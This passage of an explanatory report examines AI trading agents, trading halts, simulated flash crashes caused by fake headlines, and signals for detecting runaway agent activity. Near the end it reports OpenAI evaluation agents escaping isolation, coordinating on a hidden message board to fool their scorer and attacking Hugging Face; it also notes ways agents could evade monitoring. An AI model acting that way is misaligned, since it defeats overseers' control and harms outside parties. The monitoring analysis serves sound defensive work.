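This difference determined which remedies worked. The table shows how each remedy changed the size of the extreme falls, with the margin of error in brackets.

| Remedy | Change in extreme market falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) |
| More personalised advice | +6% (±3) |
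| Random variation added to agents' opinions | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Different risk-check settings for different clients | −52% (±6) |
| Cap on agents' total trading once it passes a threshold | −35% (±4) |
| The previous three together | −63% (±4) |

Random variation was the worst option. At the strength shown, it also cost clients more than 2% a year because the agents traded far more. The best combination had no measurable cost. Varying the settings worked best for risk checks that respond to volatility, and slowing down trades worked best for those that respond to losses.

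The number of providers did matter when something went wrong at one of them. Kohli fed the agents falsely pessimistic information for five days. The market fell by about 1.05% when only the dominant provider's agents received it, but by only 0.19% when it reached just one of ten equal providers. When every provider's agents received it, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, whether there was one dominant provider or ten equal ones. Diversity among providers limits the harm from one faulty or hacked model, but not from false news that every model reads.

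Kohli also concludes that a mix of models reduces crowding in individual shares, which is the model's closest parallel to August 2007, but the simulation supports this only weakly. Moving to ten equal providers changed the measure of crowding by 1% to 5%, about the same as the margin of error. Personalised advice reduced it by 10% to 15%.

Kohli tested the model against history by adding agents to past crises. With 10% of the market, the agents deepened the fall of early 2020 by 8.6 percentage points, but they did not deepen the much slower decline of 2008. An important limit of the simulation is that its agents follow formulas and are not language models. It also includes no outside investors who deliberately trade against the agents, and its result depends on the assumption that most agents have an automatic risk check. In Wang and Saxena's simulation with language-model traders, a shared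 reaction to one headline was enough to cause a crash.

### A breaker that does not see individual trades

The cap on total trading is hard to enforce because no single firm knows what all the agents are doing and none may publish its clients' trades. A regulator needs only the total, so in Kohli's solution each platform adds up its own clients' trades. Encryption lets the platforms combine these sums without revealing any one platform's figure, and random noise then hides each client's contribution. If the agents' combined trading passes 20% of normal daily volume, the breaker limits it to 10%.

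With ten million clients, the noise was negligible, and the private breaker reduced extreme falls by 41%, the same as a breaker that used the exact total. With only 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the breaker on many ordinary days, and it reduced extreme falls by 24%.

The design works only if platforms know which of their orders come from agents. It would also have missed the crowding of August 2007 if it counted only the net total, because the funds' purchases and sales would have roughly cancelled out. Kohli notes that detecting crowding in particular shares requires a separate total for each share, which the same method can provide.

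### Bank deposits

A bank run happens when many depositors want their money back at once, whether or not they share a position in the market. Banks keep only part of their deposits in cash, so those who withdraw first are paid and those who withdraw later may not be. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed this risk in Milan on 16 November 2026 in the speech *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr warned that agents might notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move deposits automatically. Large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without authorisation the banks could verify.

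*美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 金融界, adds that such a run could develop within minutes, too fast for banks to raise cash in their usual ways. Barr wants banks to verify the customer's consent to each specific action and technical limits on what agents can do. Checking consent would also slow a run, because a person would have to respond before the money moved.

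Barr similarly said that traders using a few models trained on overlapping data may react alike, and that one shared flaw or manipulated input could disrupt a whole market. But Barr said few firms yet used generative AI to trade autonomously. Bankers also doubt the deposit scenario. Crosman (2026) reported in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical obstacles and customers' reluctance to switch banks make a mass movement of deposits unlikely any time soon. Those obstacles should weaken as banks and payment firms make it easier for agents to connect.

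### Would requiring different models help?

A regulator worried about correlated agents might limit any one AI provider's share of a market or require firms to use several providers. The evidence supports these rules as protection against a failure at one provider, but the evidence that they would keep agents from acting alike is much weaker.

Models from different companies sometimes make less similar errors than models from the same company. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, errors on new events had a correlation of 0.75 within the Claude family and 0.62 across all pairs. If the second figure is a simple average, Claude-Qwen pairs had a correlation of about 0.53. Lowering the correlation from 0.75 to 0.53 raises the maximum effective number of independent models from 1.3 to 1.9. The gain is real but small, and it may reflect ability more than company, because the Qwen models were also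 much weaker. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of provider after accounting for capability.

Choosing models by their behavior may be better than choosing them by developer. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested combinations of forecasters on questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament. The strongest standard models made very similar predictions, while Grok 4 and a specially trained version of an open model differed more. The best combinations mixed accurate models whose errors were less alike. A regulator could similarly measure how alike agents' responses are to the same scenarios. It would need to update the results regularly because providers often replace their models.

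Even a successful rule of this kind would not change the data and positions that agents share. The funds of 2007 used programs from different firms and still ended up with similar holdings. Depositors' agents might run on unrelated models and still all move money out of a failing bank, because that is the right decision for each customer. Regulators would then have to look at agents' holdings and the rules that make them sell or withdraw, and spread out the timing of those sales and withdrawals where they can.

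Firms also have little reason to diversify on their own. Each deployer wants the most capable model available, and the benefit of a more varied market goes mostly to others. As Ross and colleagues point out, this is a collective action problem that no single deployer can solve.

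## What a trading halt does and when it fails

A trading halt, or circuit breaker, applies to every trader at once, so it does not depend on any one deployer's goodwill. US stock markets introduced halts in 1988 in response to the crash of October 1987. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) cites a count of more than 30 countries with halts or similar rules.

Under the current US rule, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. Trading stops again at 13%, and at 20% it stops for the rest of the day.

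Other rules resemble halts but work differently. A price band lets trading continue only at prices within a set range. A speed limit restricts how fast traders may act, even when nothing is wrong. A kill switch stops only one agent or firm.

Exchanges often combine these tools. In June 2010 the SEC approved a plain halt for individual shares, which stopped trading for five minutes after a 10% move within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Its successor, Limit Up-Limit Down, first keeps the price of a large company's share within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

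### How a pause can help

A trading halt gives buyers time to respond to a sudden fall in price. If a share falls 5% in four minutes and no news explains it, a fund manager who thinks it is now cheap has to notice the fall, check for news and find the cash to buy. Without a halt, programs may keep selling in the meantime. A halt also gives a firm time to discover that its own software is malfunctioning, and lets traders withdraw orders they placed when the price was very different. CFTC commissioner Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" of this kind after the 2010 crash.

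Kårvik, Noss and colleagues (2018) tested whether slower buyers would use the time a halt gives them in the Bank of England working paper *The deeds of speed*. They built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple traders follow their own rules, and fitted it to exchange-rate data for sterling and the dollar. Prices stayed stable when all the traders acted about equally often, but flash crashes appeared when some acted much more often than others, and became more common as the gap in speed widened. In these crashes, fast market makers withdrew and other fast traders sold as the price fell, before a slower trader who had a view of the currency's value could buy. Halts made the crashes rarer and smaller by giving this slower trader time to act.

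The simulation included such a buyer by design, so it cannot show that real markets have enough such buyers. Real traders may also change their behavior because a halt is near, but the simulated traders followed fixed rules and did not.

### Five seconds in May 2010

The best-known success of a halt is the five-second pause in the E-mini on 6 May 2010. A CME safeguard named Stop Logic, which Kirilenko and colleagues describe in detail, triggered the pause. Stop Logic checks whether a chain of stop-loss orders is about to push the price past a limit, which for the E-mini was six index points, a little over half of one percent. If so, the exchange stops executing trades but still lets traders enter, change and cancel orders. It then reopens with an auction, as it does each morning, which brings waiting buyers and sellers together at one price.

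This trigger responds to orders that have not yet traded, so it can act before most of the damage is done. The exchange can use this trigger only because it holds those orders.

The timing is the main evidence that the pause worked. The E-mini reached its low at 2:45:28 p.m., the second in which the pause began, and started to recover after trading resumed. CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, according to the futures industry body FIA. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving traders time to supply liquidity, but it owns the exchange and had an interest in saying this.

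Selling continued during the rebound. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that the mutual fund's program kept running until 2:51. An earlier version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues found that long-term sellers sold more than 110,000 contracts, net of their purchases, during the rebound. They had sold about 80,000 during the fall, over a shorter period. Prices rose anyway, so the main change must have been on the buying side.

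This does not prove that the pause brought the buyers back, because the price had already fallen about 5% and some buyers might have come at that price anyway. Five seconds is too short for a person to study a company or raise money, so the first buyers to return were probably programs and traders who were already watching. A market without such traders might need a much longer pause, or might not recover at all.

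CME Group noted that shares of Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, among others, kept falling after the pause. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in all three under its own rules, but those rules did not bind other exchanges. According to Compliance Week, regulators later asked whether this difference in rules had worsened the shortage of buyers.

### How a halt can speed up a fall

Traders who expect a halt may sell sooner to avoid being unable to sell later. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in theory that this rush can make prices less stable. Economists call the pull of a price towards the halt threshold the magnet effect.

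Chen and colleagues showed that it can arise even when all traders are careful and the market otherwise works perfectly. Their model has two investors who disagree about a share's future dividends. Normally the price is the average of their valuations, weighted by wealth. If an optimist with 80% of the wealth values the share at $100 and a pessimist with 20% values it at $90, the price is about $98.

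Now suppose the market will close once the price falls to a set level. An optimist who has borrowed to buy shares could not sell them after the close and might be unable to repay the loan, so the optimist has to repay it before the market closes. The price at that moment depends only on the pessimist, who would pay $90. As the price nears the set level, the optimist starts selling early, which lowers the price further and makes the halt more likely.

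A trading halt makes the price more likely to fall to the threshold that triggers it. This effect is negligible when the price is far from the threshold and grows as the price approaches it. Price records from before the halt existed therefore understate how often the price will fall that far, and a regulator who relies on them may set the threshold too close to the current price.

China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large shares fell 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 4 January, the first day the rule applied, the index fell 5%, then reached 7% only seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both thresholds again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

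China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two US thresholds, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the market closed. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) examined prices, volatility and traders' behavior on both days and concluded that the halts had failed. But Chinese shares had been unstable since 2015, and some of the fall would probably have happened without the rule.

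The first US market-wide halt went much the same way. On 27 October 1997, trading stopped for 30 minutes after the Dow Jones index fell 350 points, or 4.54%. Once trading resumed, prices fell to the next threshold in 24 minutes, and the market closed early. Prices steadied the next day, and regulators later set the thresholds much further apart.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, adds data that support the model's predictions but does not conclude that halts are always harmful. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a halt can leave investors better off if much of their trading is irrational speculation, and worse off if they mostly trade to share risk. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the magnet effect was weaker when the halt depended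 on how much the price was fluctuating instead of how far it had fallen.

An AI agent could cause a magnet effect if it knew the halt rule or learned from experience that halts keep traders from selling. The thresholds are public, so a capable agent may well know them already.

### Measuring how language models trade in a crash

Wang and Saxena ran the most detailed test so far of halts in a market with language-model traders. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each managing 300 shares. Each model received 108 market snapshots three times and had to reply each time with an order to buy, sell or hold. The snapshots combined nine recent price changes, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise, with three companies and two kinds of holding, one just bought and one already 3% below its purchase price. Half of the snapshots included an unsourced headline about an SEC investigation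 into the company's accounts.

Wang and Saxena then showed the models four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The table gives the share of replies in which each model sold. When the models sold in response to the invented headline, they sold all or nearly all of the holding.

| False news | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented report of an SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
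| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the hacked Associated Press account, 2013 | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna usually responded to the Associated Press and Pentagon hoaxes by saying that the news needed confirmation. When the Associated Press tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, often holding back because it recognized the 2013 hack. It sold in 96% when Wang and Saxena replaced the name with "the President", so remembering old hoaxes will not protect an agent from a new one.

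Without any news, the models behaved very differently. Luna did not trade. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and the holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just bought the shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money. Luna could therefore help start a crash after a headline but would not deepen one by reacting to prices, whereas DeepSeek could do both.

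### A market with 400 agents

The simulated market had one share, worth exactly $100, and ran for an hour in one-second steps. Each second the price changed by

λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + a small random amount.

The factor λ began at $0.0004 per share, so a sale of 300 shares moved the price by 12 cents. To imitate the loss of liquidity in 2010, λ rose up to fivefold when prices became volatile. Value traders made up the other side of the market. They bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100 and sold at the same rate for every dollar above it.

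These numbers explain most of the results. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, and value traders buy at that rate only when the price is $2.50 too low. In the simulation, this program lowered the price by 2.6%. A larger program sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second, and lowered the price by 9.2%, about as much as the 2010 crash.

Four hundred agents with 300 shares each also hold 120,000 shares. Each agent made one decision every four minutes, which is the fastest that TradingAgents, a popular open-source trading system, can make one. If all 400 sell after the same headline, they sell 500 shares a second, and the price has to fall about $6.25 before value traders buy at that rate. The average fall in the simulation was larger, about 9.6%, presumably because the orders arrived unevenly and the market became less liquid as the price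 moved.

Wang and Saxena counted any price fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. After the fake headline, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash in 2% of runs, 200 agents in 92%, and 300 or more in every run. The other two models gave similar results. The price recovered within minutes, but in runs with 400 agents, the agents' owners ended up 5.2% worse off than if the agents had not sold. An attacker who had bet on a fall before posting the headline would have profited without hacking any agents.

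The 2010-sized crash deepened to 17.3% with DeepSeek agents, which sold once their own holdings had lost money. With 400 Gemini agents the fall was 10.8%, and with Luna it stayed at 9.2%. The near doubling therefore occurred with only one model, which sells into falling prices, and other models may not behave the same way.

In most runs, the agents drew on the decisions measured earlier instead of asking a model each time. Wang and Saxena checked this shortcut by having Luna decide live for every agent in the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five with 400, as it had with the earlier decisions.

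### Why the exchange pause never started

Limit Up-Limit Down, the exchange pause, did not start in any of the 300 headline runs or in any of 1,500 runs with the four real hoaxes.

A crash that takes a few minutes can pull the band down with it, because the band is based on a moving average. Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The average over the last five minutes covers one minute at $100 and four minutes at an average of $96, which comes to $96.80. The bottom of the band is 5% below that, at $91.96, so the price has fallen 8% without reaching it. Even if the price does reach it, it has to stay there for 15 seconds before trading pauses. The slowness of language models makes this kind of crash more likely.

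The rule did trigger when the large sell program caused the crash, pausing trading about twice per run. The pauses reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%, which was still larger than the 9.2% fall without the agents.

Wang and Saxena compared the exchange rule with controls in the software around the model. One, an automatic freeze, blocked new orders from the agents for ten minutes if the price dropped within a minute by more than three standard deviations of its usual one-minute change. The freeze did not depend on the language model. Another control, the hard loss limit, capped each holding at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading after it lost 3%. They also tested a rule that an agent may act on news only if a second source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

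| Control | Fake headline | Smaller sell program | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no control | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Last three together | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

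The freeze succeeded partly because its trigger was sensitive. With random movements of about one cent a second, three standard deviations come to less than 25 cents, or a quarter of one percent. The exchange's band is 20 times as wide. An exchange could hardly halt a whole market for such a small move, but the freeze halted only the agents, and the value traders kept buying.

Requiring a second source prevented the headline crash but had no effect when agents were reacting to prices. The check may also be less reliable than the table suggests, because news outlets copy one another. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs.

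### Stop trading or sell?

The hard loss limit makes an agent keep its shares after a loss, whereas a stop-loss order sells them. When Wang and Saxena replaced the limit with stop-loss orders at the same 3% threshold in the simulation, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each round of sales pushed more agents past 3%, which triggered the next round. The freeze did not help, because stop-loss orders bypassed it and went straight to the market. With the freeze on, the larger sell program still caused a collapse in all 150 runs.

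Stop-loss orders in 2010 and the risk checks in Kohli's simulation did similar harm. A collapse of more than half is probably an extreme case, since every agent had the same 3% threshold, and varied settings like those Kohli tested might make the fall smaller. Still, a safeguard that protects one investor by selling can harm everyone when thousands of agents use it.

If the bad news is true, halting an agent leaves its owner with a share that should fall in price. Wang and Saxena tested this case by lowering the share's real value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners did 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse than investors who held their shares. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price settled at almost exactly the new value. On average, the frozen investors did better because the agents would have sold near the bottom. This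 might not hold for a share that keeps falling for days.

### False alarms and agents that act at different times

A sensitive trigger also stops trading when nothing is wrong. In an hour with no shock, the freeze started an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents, whose trades moved the price more. Each freeze lasted ten minutes, so the Gemini agents would be kept out of the market for up to 24 minutes of the hour on average. Raising the threshold from three to five standard deviations reduced the averages to 0.2 and 1.5 freezes. Together with the loss limit, the freeze with the higher threshold still kept every price fall within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents.

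When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline crash occurred in 13% of runs with 400 agents, down from 100%. With 600 agents, it still occurred in 97% of runs. Dividing each sale into smaller orders also raised the number of agents needed for a crash but did not remove the danger.

Faster agents made a crash worse once it had begun. When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the 2010-sized crash reached 35.9%, because they sold more before value traders could absorb the earlier sales.

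The simulation covers only one thinly traded share, and crashing a deeper market would take more agents. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough, about 1% of the agent accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026, but they would all have to hold the same share and rely on the same model. The value traders always knew the share's true value and never ran out of money, which makes recovery easier than in a real crisis. Nobody told the language models about any halt, so the experiment did not test whether they would rush to sell before one. Because of these limits, the exact percentages matter less than the comparison between controls, which held across 15 versions of the market.

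### Conditions for a halt to work

*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes halts as "ill-understood and understudied", but the evidence points to three conditions that a halt has to meet.

The trigger has to respond before most of the damage is done. Stop Logic did so in 2010 because it reacted to waiting orders. Limit Up-Limit Down reacted too late in the simulation, and no price-based trigger would have caught the quant losses of August 2007. Agents that share code or computing power may have no common price, so a halt for them would need a trigger based on something else.

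The halt also has to bind the agents causing the trouble, and one exchange's rule may not reach them. Subrahmanyam's theory suggests that even when a halt covers two markets, traders who expect it may move from the larger market to the smaller one, where prices then become less stable. A freeze inside each agent's software avoids this problem, but only if the deployer installs it. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents, and none described a halt that works without waiting for the language model. They also examined the seven designs with released code and found none that enforced a loss limit outside the model. If deployers do not add such controls, an access provider might have to.

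Finally, a halt works only if someone who can judge value returns to the market. When Wang and Saxena halved the value traders' demand, the larger sell program alone lowered the price by 18.4% instead of 9.2%, and with 400 agents the price fell by 31.6%. Stock investors can judge value by comparing the price with a company's profits. A marketplace where agents hire other agents may have few outsiders who can make a similar comparison, so a pause could prevent further bad decisions but might leave work undone until the original agents start again.

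## Detecting runaway activity where there is no price

Nearly every halt in finance relies on a price, a public number that updates constantly and has years of records showing how far it normally moves. A price also combines the actions of everyone in the market, so the regulator doesn't need to know who is trading or why. Distorting a price for long is usually expensive, because it means buying too high or selling too low.

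Agents that exchange messages, share code or pass work to one another may produce no price, but a regulator can still look for self-reinforcing loops. The gain of a loop is the size of a disturbance after one trip around it, divided by its size before. Activity in a loop is runaway if the gain exceeds 1. After 20 trips, a disturbance is 12% of its original size if the gain is 0.9, and almost seven times its original size if the gain is 1.1.

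### The $23 million book

In April 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs formed a runaway loop on Amazon. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how a member of Eisen's biology laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each.

Eisen watched the page and worked out the rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. The gain of the loop is the product of the two:

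0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684.

Both prices therefore rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57. Multiplying that by 1.2684 eight times gives about $23.7 million, the peak price on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. Starting from about that level, the loop would have taken 51 days to reach the peak.

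Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own a copy and charged enough to cover buying profnath's if an order came in. But with profnath's rule in place, any markup above 0.17% would have made the gain exceed 1, and neither program capped its price.

The book had a public price, but nobody was comparing it with a normal range. If Amazon had flagged any new book listed at more than ten times the price of the cheapest used copy, the alarm would have gone off on the fifth day, with the price starting at $134.97. An alarm based on the number of price changes would never have gone off, because each seller changed its price once a day whether the book cost $100 or $20 million.

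### The branching ratio

Messages, orders and tasks are often easier to count than to measure in dollars. The branching ratio, *n*, is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. One event from outside triggers *n* events, which trigger *n*² more, and so on. If *n* is below 1, the expected size of the whole cascade, including the original event, is

1 + *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *n*).

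This gives 5 events when *n* is 0.8 and 20 when it is 0.95, so a small rise in *n* near 1 makes cascades much larger. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit and a cascade may never die out. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) estimated *n* at 0.798 for data packets from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which implies cascades of about five packets.

The branching ratio *n* determines whether activity grows, but how fast it grows also depends on how quickly one event triggers the next. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) gives the growth rate in a simple case as (*n* − 1) divided by the typical delay. With *n* at 1.1, activity doubles in about seven minutes if the delay is one minute, and in about a week if it is one day.

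Counting events can also miss growth in their size. On Amazon, each price change triggered exactly one other, so *n* stayed at 1 while the price rose by 27% a day. An alarm for agents would need to measure both the number of events and how much money or work each one involves.

### Can it warn of a crash?

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated *n* for price changes in the E-mini, the futures contract in which the 2010 crash began. Market records do not show which price change triggered which, so they fitted a Hawkes process, a model in which every event temporarily makes another more likely:

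rate at time *t* = μ + *n* × Σ β e^(−β(*t* − *t*ᵢ)).

Here μ is the background rate of events caused from outside, for example by news. The sum covers all past events, which occurred at times *t*ᵢ, and 1/β is roughly how long an event's influence lasts. Fitting the model means finding the values of μ, *n* and β that best fit the observed event times.

They found that *n* rose from about 0.3 in 1998–2000 to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, as automated trading spread. They then compared two days in 2010 when the market fell. On 27 April it fell after a downgrade of Greece's debt, and *n* stayed within its normal range. On 6 May *n* climbed from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 at 2:45 p.m. It was already abnormal at about 2:30, when trading was speeding up no faster than it had on 27 April. A regulator watching *n* might have had about 15 minutes' warning, though two days picked out afterwards are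 weak evidence that *n* would work as an alarm.

The main objection is that the estimate of *n* depends on the model. In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) used a model in which each event's influence fades much more slowly than in Filimonov and Sornette's, and found *n* close to 1 throughout 1998–2011. They also simulated markets in which *n* was always exactly 1 and only the fastest reactions sped up over the years. Filimonov and Sornette's method, applied to this simulated data, wrongly gave an *n* that was below 1 and rising. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud reserved judgement on the crash warning.

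Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, proposed an estimate that avoids choosing a model. It needs only the number of events in each of many equal periods:

*n* ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance).

If messages arrive independently, the variance equals the mean and *n* is 0. If a platform averages 100 messages a minute with a variance of 2,500, *n* is about 0.8. With ten-second periods, this formula gave results for 6 May 2010 similar to the original ones. But as Hardiman and Bouchaud lengthened the periods, the estimate for 2010 rose towards 1, so the user still has to choose a period length.

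Filimonov and Sornette replied that long records mix calm and busy periods, which can look like events triggering one another. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), they generated independent events, for which *n* is 0 by definition, and changed only the background rate from time to time. The fitted *n* was close to 1. They concluded that the claim that a market's *n* is always near 1 was unsupported, and they stood by their own results.

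*Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) notes that the dispute has lasted for more than a decade, and recent work has added difficulties. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (Lee, 2026) found that about half of the recorded changes in the best quotes for heavily traded US stocks were brief states, mostly produced by the way the data feed combines several exchanges. Sornette found an error in the other direction. In simulations, a short episode with *n* at 1.35 inside a calm period typically produced an overall estimate of 0.96, so a standard fit can make a real runaway look like a market that is only close to running away.

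The exact value of *n* is therefore a poor basis for an alarm. A change in *n* may be more useful, provided *n* is measured the same way each time, but *n* does not always change much when a market is in trouble. In *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026), the typical value was 0.952 in normal periods and 0.956 in stressed ones.

The same method works without prices. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) applied it to chat messages and warned that a changing background rate biases the result. Platforms for agents might avoid much of this difficulty by recording which message an agent was answering, or which agent started another. They could then count triggered events directly, correcting for recent events that have not yet had time to trigger others.

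Sornette's analysis of the 2015 outbreak of the disease MERS in South Korea estimated who had probably infected whom, and found that people who fell ill from 28 May onwards infected fewer than one other person on average. The usual measure of spread fell below 1 about two weeks later. In real time, though, the method would have shown the decline only a few days sooner than the usual measure.

### Five signals for agents

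The simplest signal is the **rate of messages or transactions**, which many access providers already count for billing. It detects agents that provoke one another into acting more often, but misses loops like the one on Amazon, where the amounts grow but the rate of actions does not. Deployers can stay under a threshold by slowing their agents down, and agents can pack several requests into one message.

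**Near-duplicate actions** by many agents at once can reveal a correlated response that the branching ratio misses. When 400 simulated agents sold after one fake headline, the headline could have triggered every sale without any sale triggering another. But this signal would also flag thousands of agents checking the same train timetable, and it would miss agents that divide a harmful task among themselves. Because a language model can easily reword a request, it is better to compare the account, file or supplier each action affects than to compare the wording.

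When agents can start other agents, the average number each one starts is a branching ratio. If that ratio is 1.1 and each generation takes an hour, the newest generation after a day is about ten times as large as the first. Counting new agents would miss a group that grows by recruiting agents already running. A deployer could also hide growth by opening accounts under different names.

**Concentration of computing use** is harder to disguise, since every call to a language model uses computing power. A cloud host can see when one customer or task uses a rapidly growing share of its capacity. But it cannot easily tell runaway activity from a large legitimate job, and it would not notice simple programs like the two booksellers', which use little computing power. If the work were split among several hosts, each would see only part of it.

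**Changes in who talks to whom** can reveal coordination before it does damage. Without reading any messages, a platform might notice that agents with no previous contact have formed a tight group, or that one agent is suddenly contacting hundreds of others. This signal fails if agents move to an unmonitored channel, or if they never communicate and all react to the same reputation score.

All five are probably easier to distort than a price. They also come from logs, so their reliability depends on who keeps the logs. An access provider's own count is more trustworthy than an agent's report of what it did.

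### The arithmetic of false alarms

Runaways are rare and a monitoring system makes many checks, so most of its alarms will be false even if it is accurate. Filimonov and Sornette treated *n* as abnormal when it rose above the level that 95% of readings stay below. They updated *n* every five minutes, or 81 times in a 6.75-hour trading day. About 5% of ordinary readings exceed that level, which makes about four a day and 1,000 a year. If there were one flash crash a year, about one abnormal reading in 1,000 would point to it. Many of the false readings would come in clusters, because consecutive readings are calculated from overlapping periods.

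The same calculation applies to a platform for agents. Suppose the platform checks a signal every minute, a false alarm has a 1 in 1,000 chance in any calm minute, and the alarm catches 90% of real runaways, which happen twice a year. The first row of the table shows the result. The other rows show the results if the platform acts only when two such signals trigger alarms together.

| Alarm | False alarms a year | Runaways caught a year | Share of alarms that are real |
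|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 526 | 1.8 | 0.3% |
| Two signals with unrelated errors | 0.5 | 1.6 | 75% |
| Two signals, where the second also goes off in a fifth of the first's false alarms | 105 | 1.6 | 1.5% |

A second signal helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first, but they often won't be. For example, when a company launches a thousand agents at nine in the morning, messages, new agents and computing use all rise. Combining computing use with changes in which agents message each other would probably work better than combining two measures of volume.

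How many false alarms a platform can tolerate depends on what each alarm triggers. It could tolerate ten a week if an employee only had to review each one, but it would be hard to tolerate that many if each one stopped every agent. The sensitive price-based freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulation was tolerable partly because it let other traders continue.

### The OpenAI evaluation of July 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents ran out of control where there was no price. The evaluation organisation METR sent two employees and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records and warned that some errors probably remained, so the report's figures are approximate.

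OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their skill at cybersecurity tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Late on 8 July, one agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages where others could read them. This grew into an unsanctioned message board that about 1,200 agents eventually used.

Their shared aim was to fool the system they believed would score their work. Some agents became coordinators, and one of them sent close to 20% of all assignments on 9 July. On 11 July the group attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for clues about the scoring. About 700 agents took part. Most of the coordinators stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

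The count depends heavily on the method, as it did in Lee's stock data. The message board held about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files. METR pieced them together into just over 70,000 messages and files.

Growth was also uneven. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. Over the next three, the number of agents rose to 76, but the number of new messages fell to 765. An alarm triggered by a rising message rate would not have gone off that night. The rate peaked on 11 July, but OpenAI had started more agents that day and the day before, and these arrivals could have looked like growth from within in a simple estimate of *n*. Sornette's method tests for both external arrivals and internal growth. In simulations of a purely external surge, it raised a false alarm less than 1% of the time, although a wrong assumption about how long an event's influence lasts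 could still produce a wrong result.

### Which alarm would have gone off?

Nobody was running the five signals in either case, so the table gives a judgement of when each would have gone off.

| Signal | Amazon book, 2011 | OpenAI evaluation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
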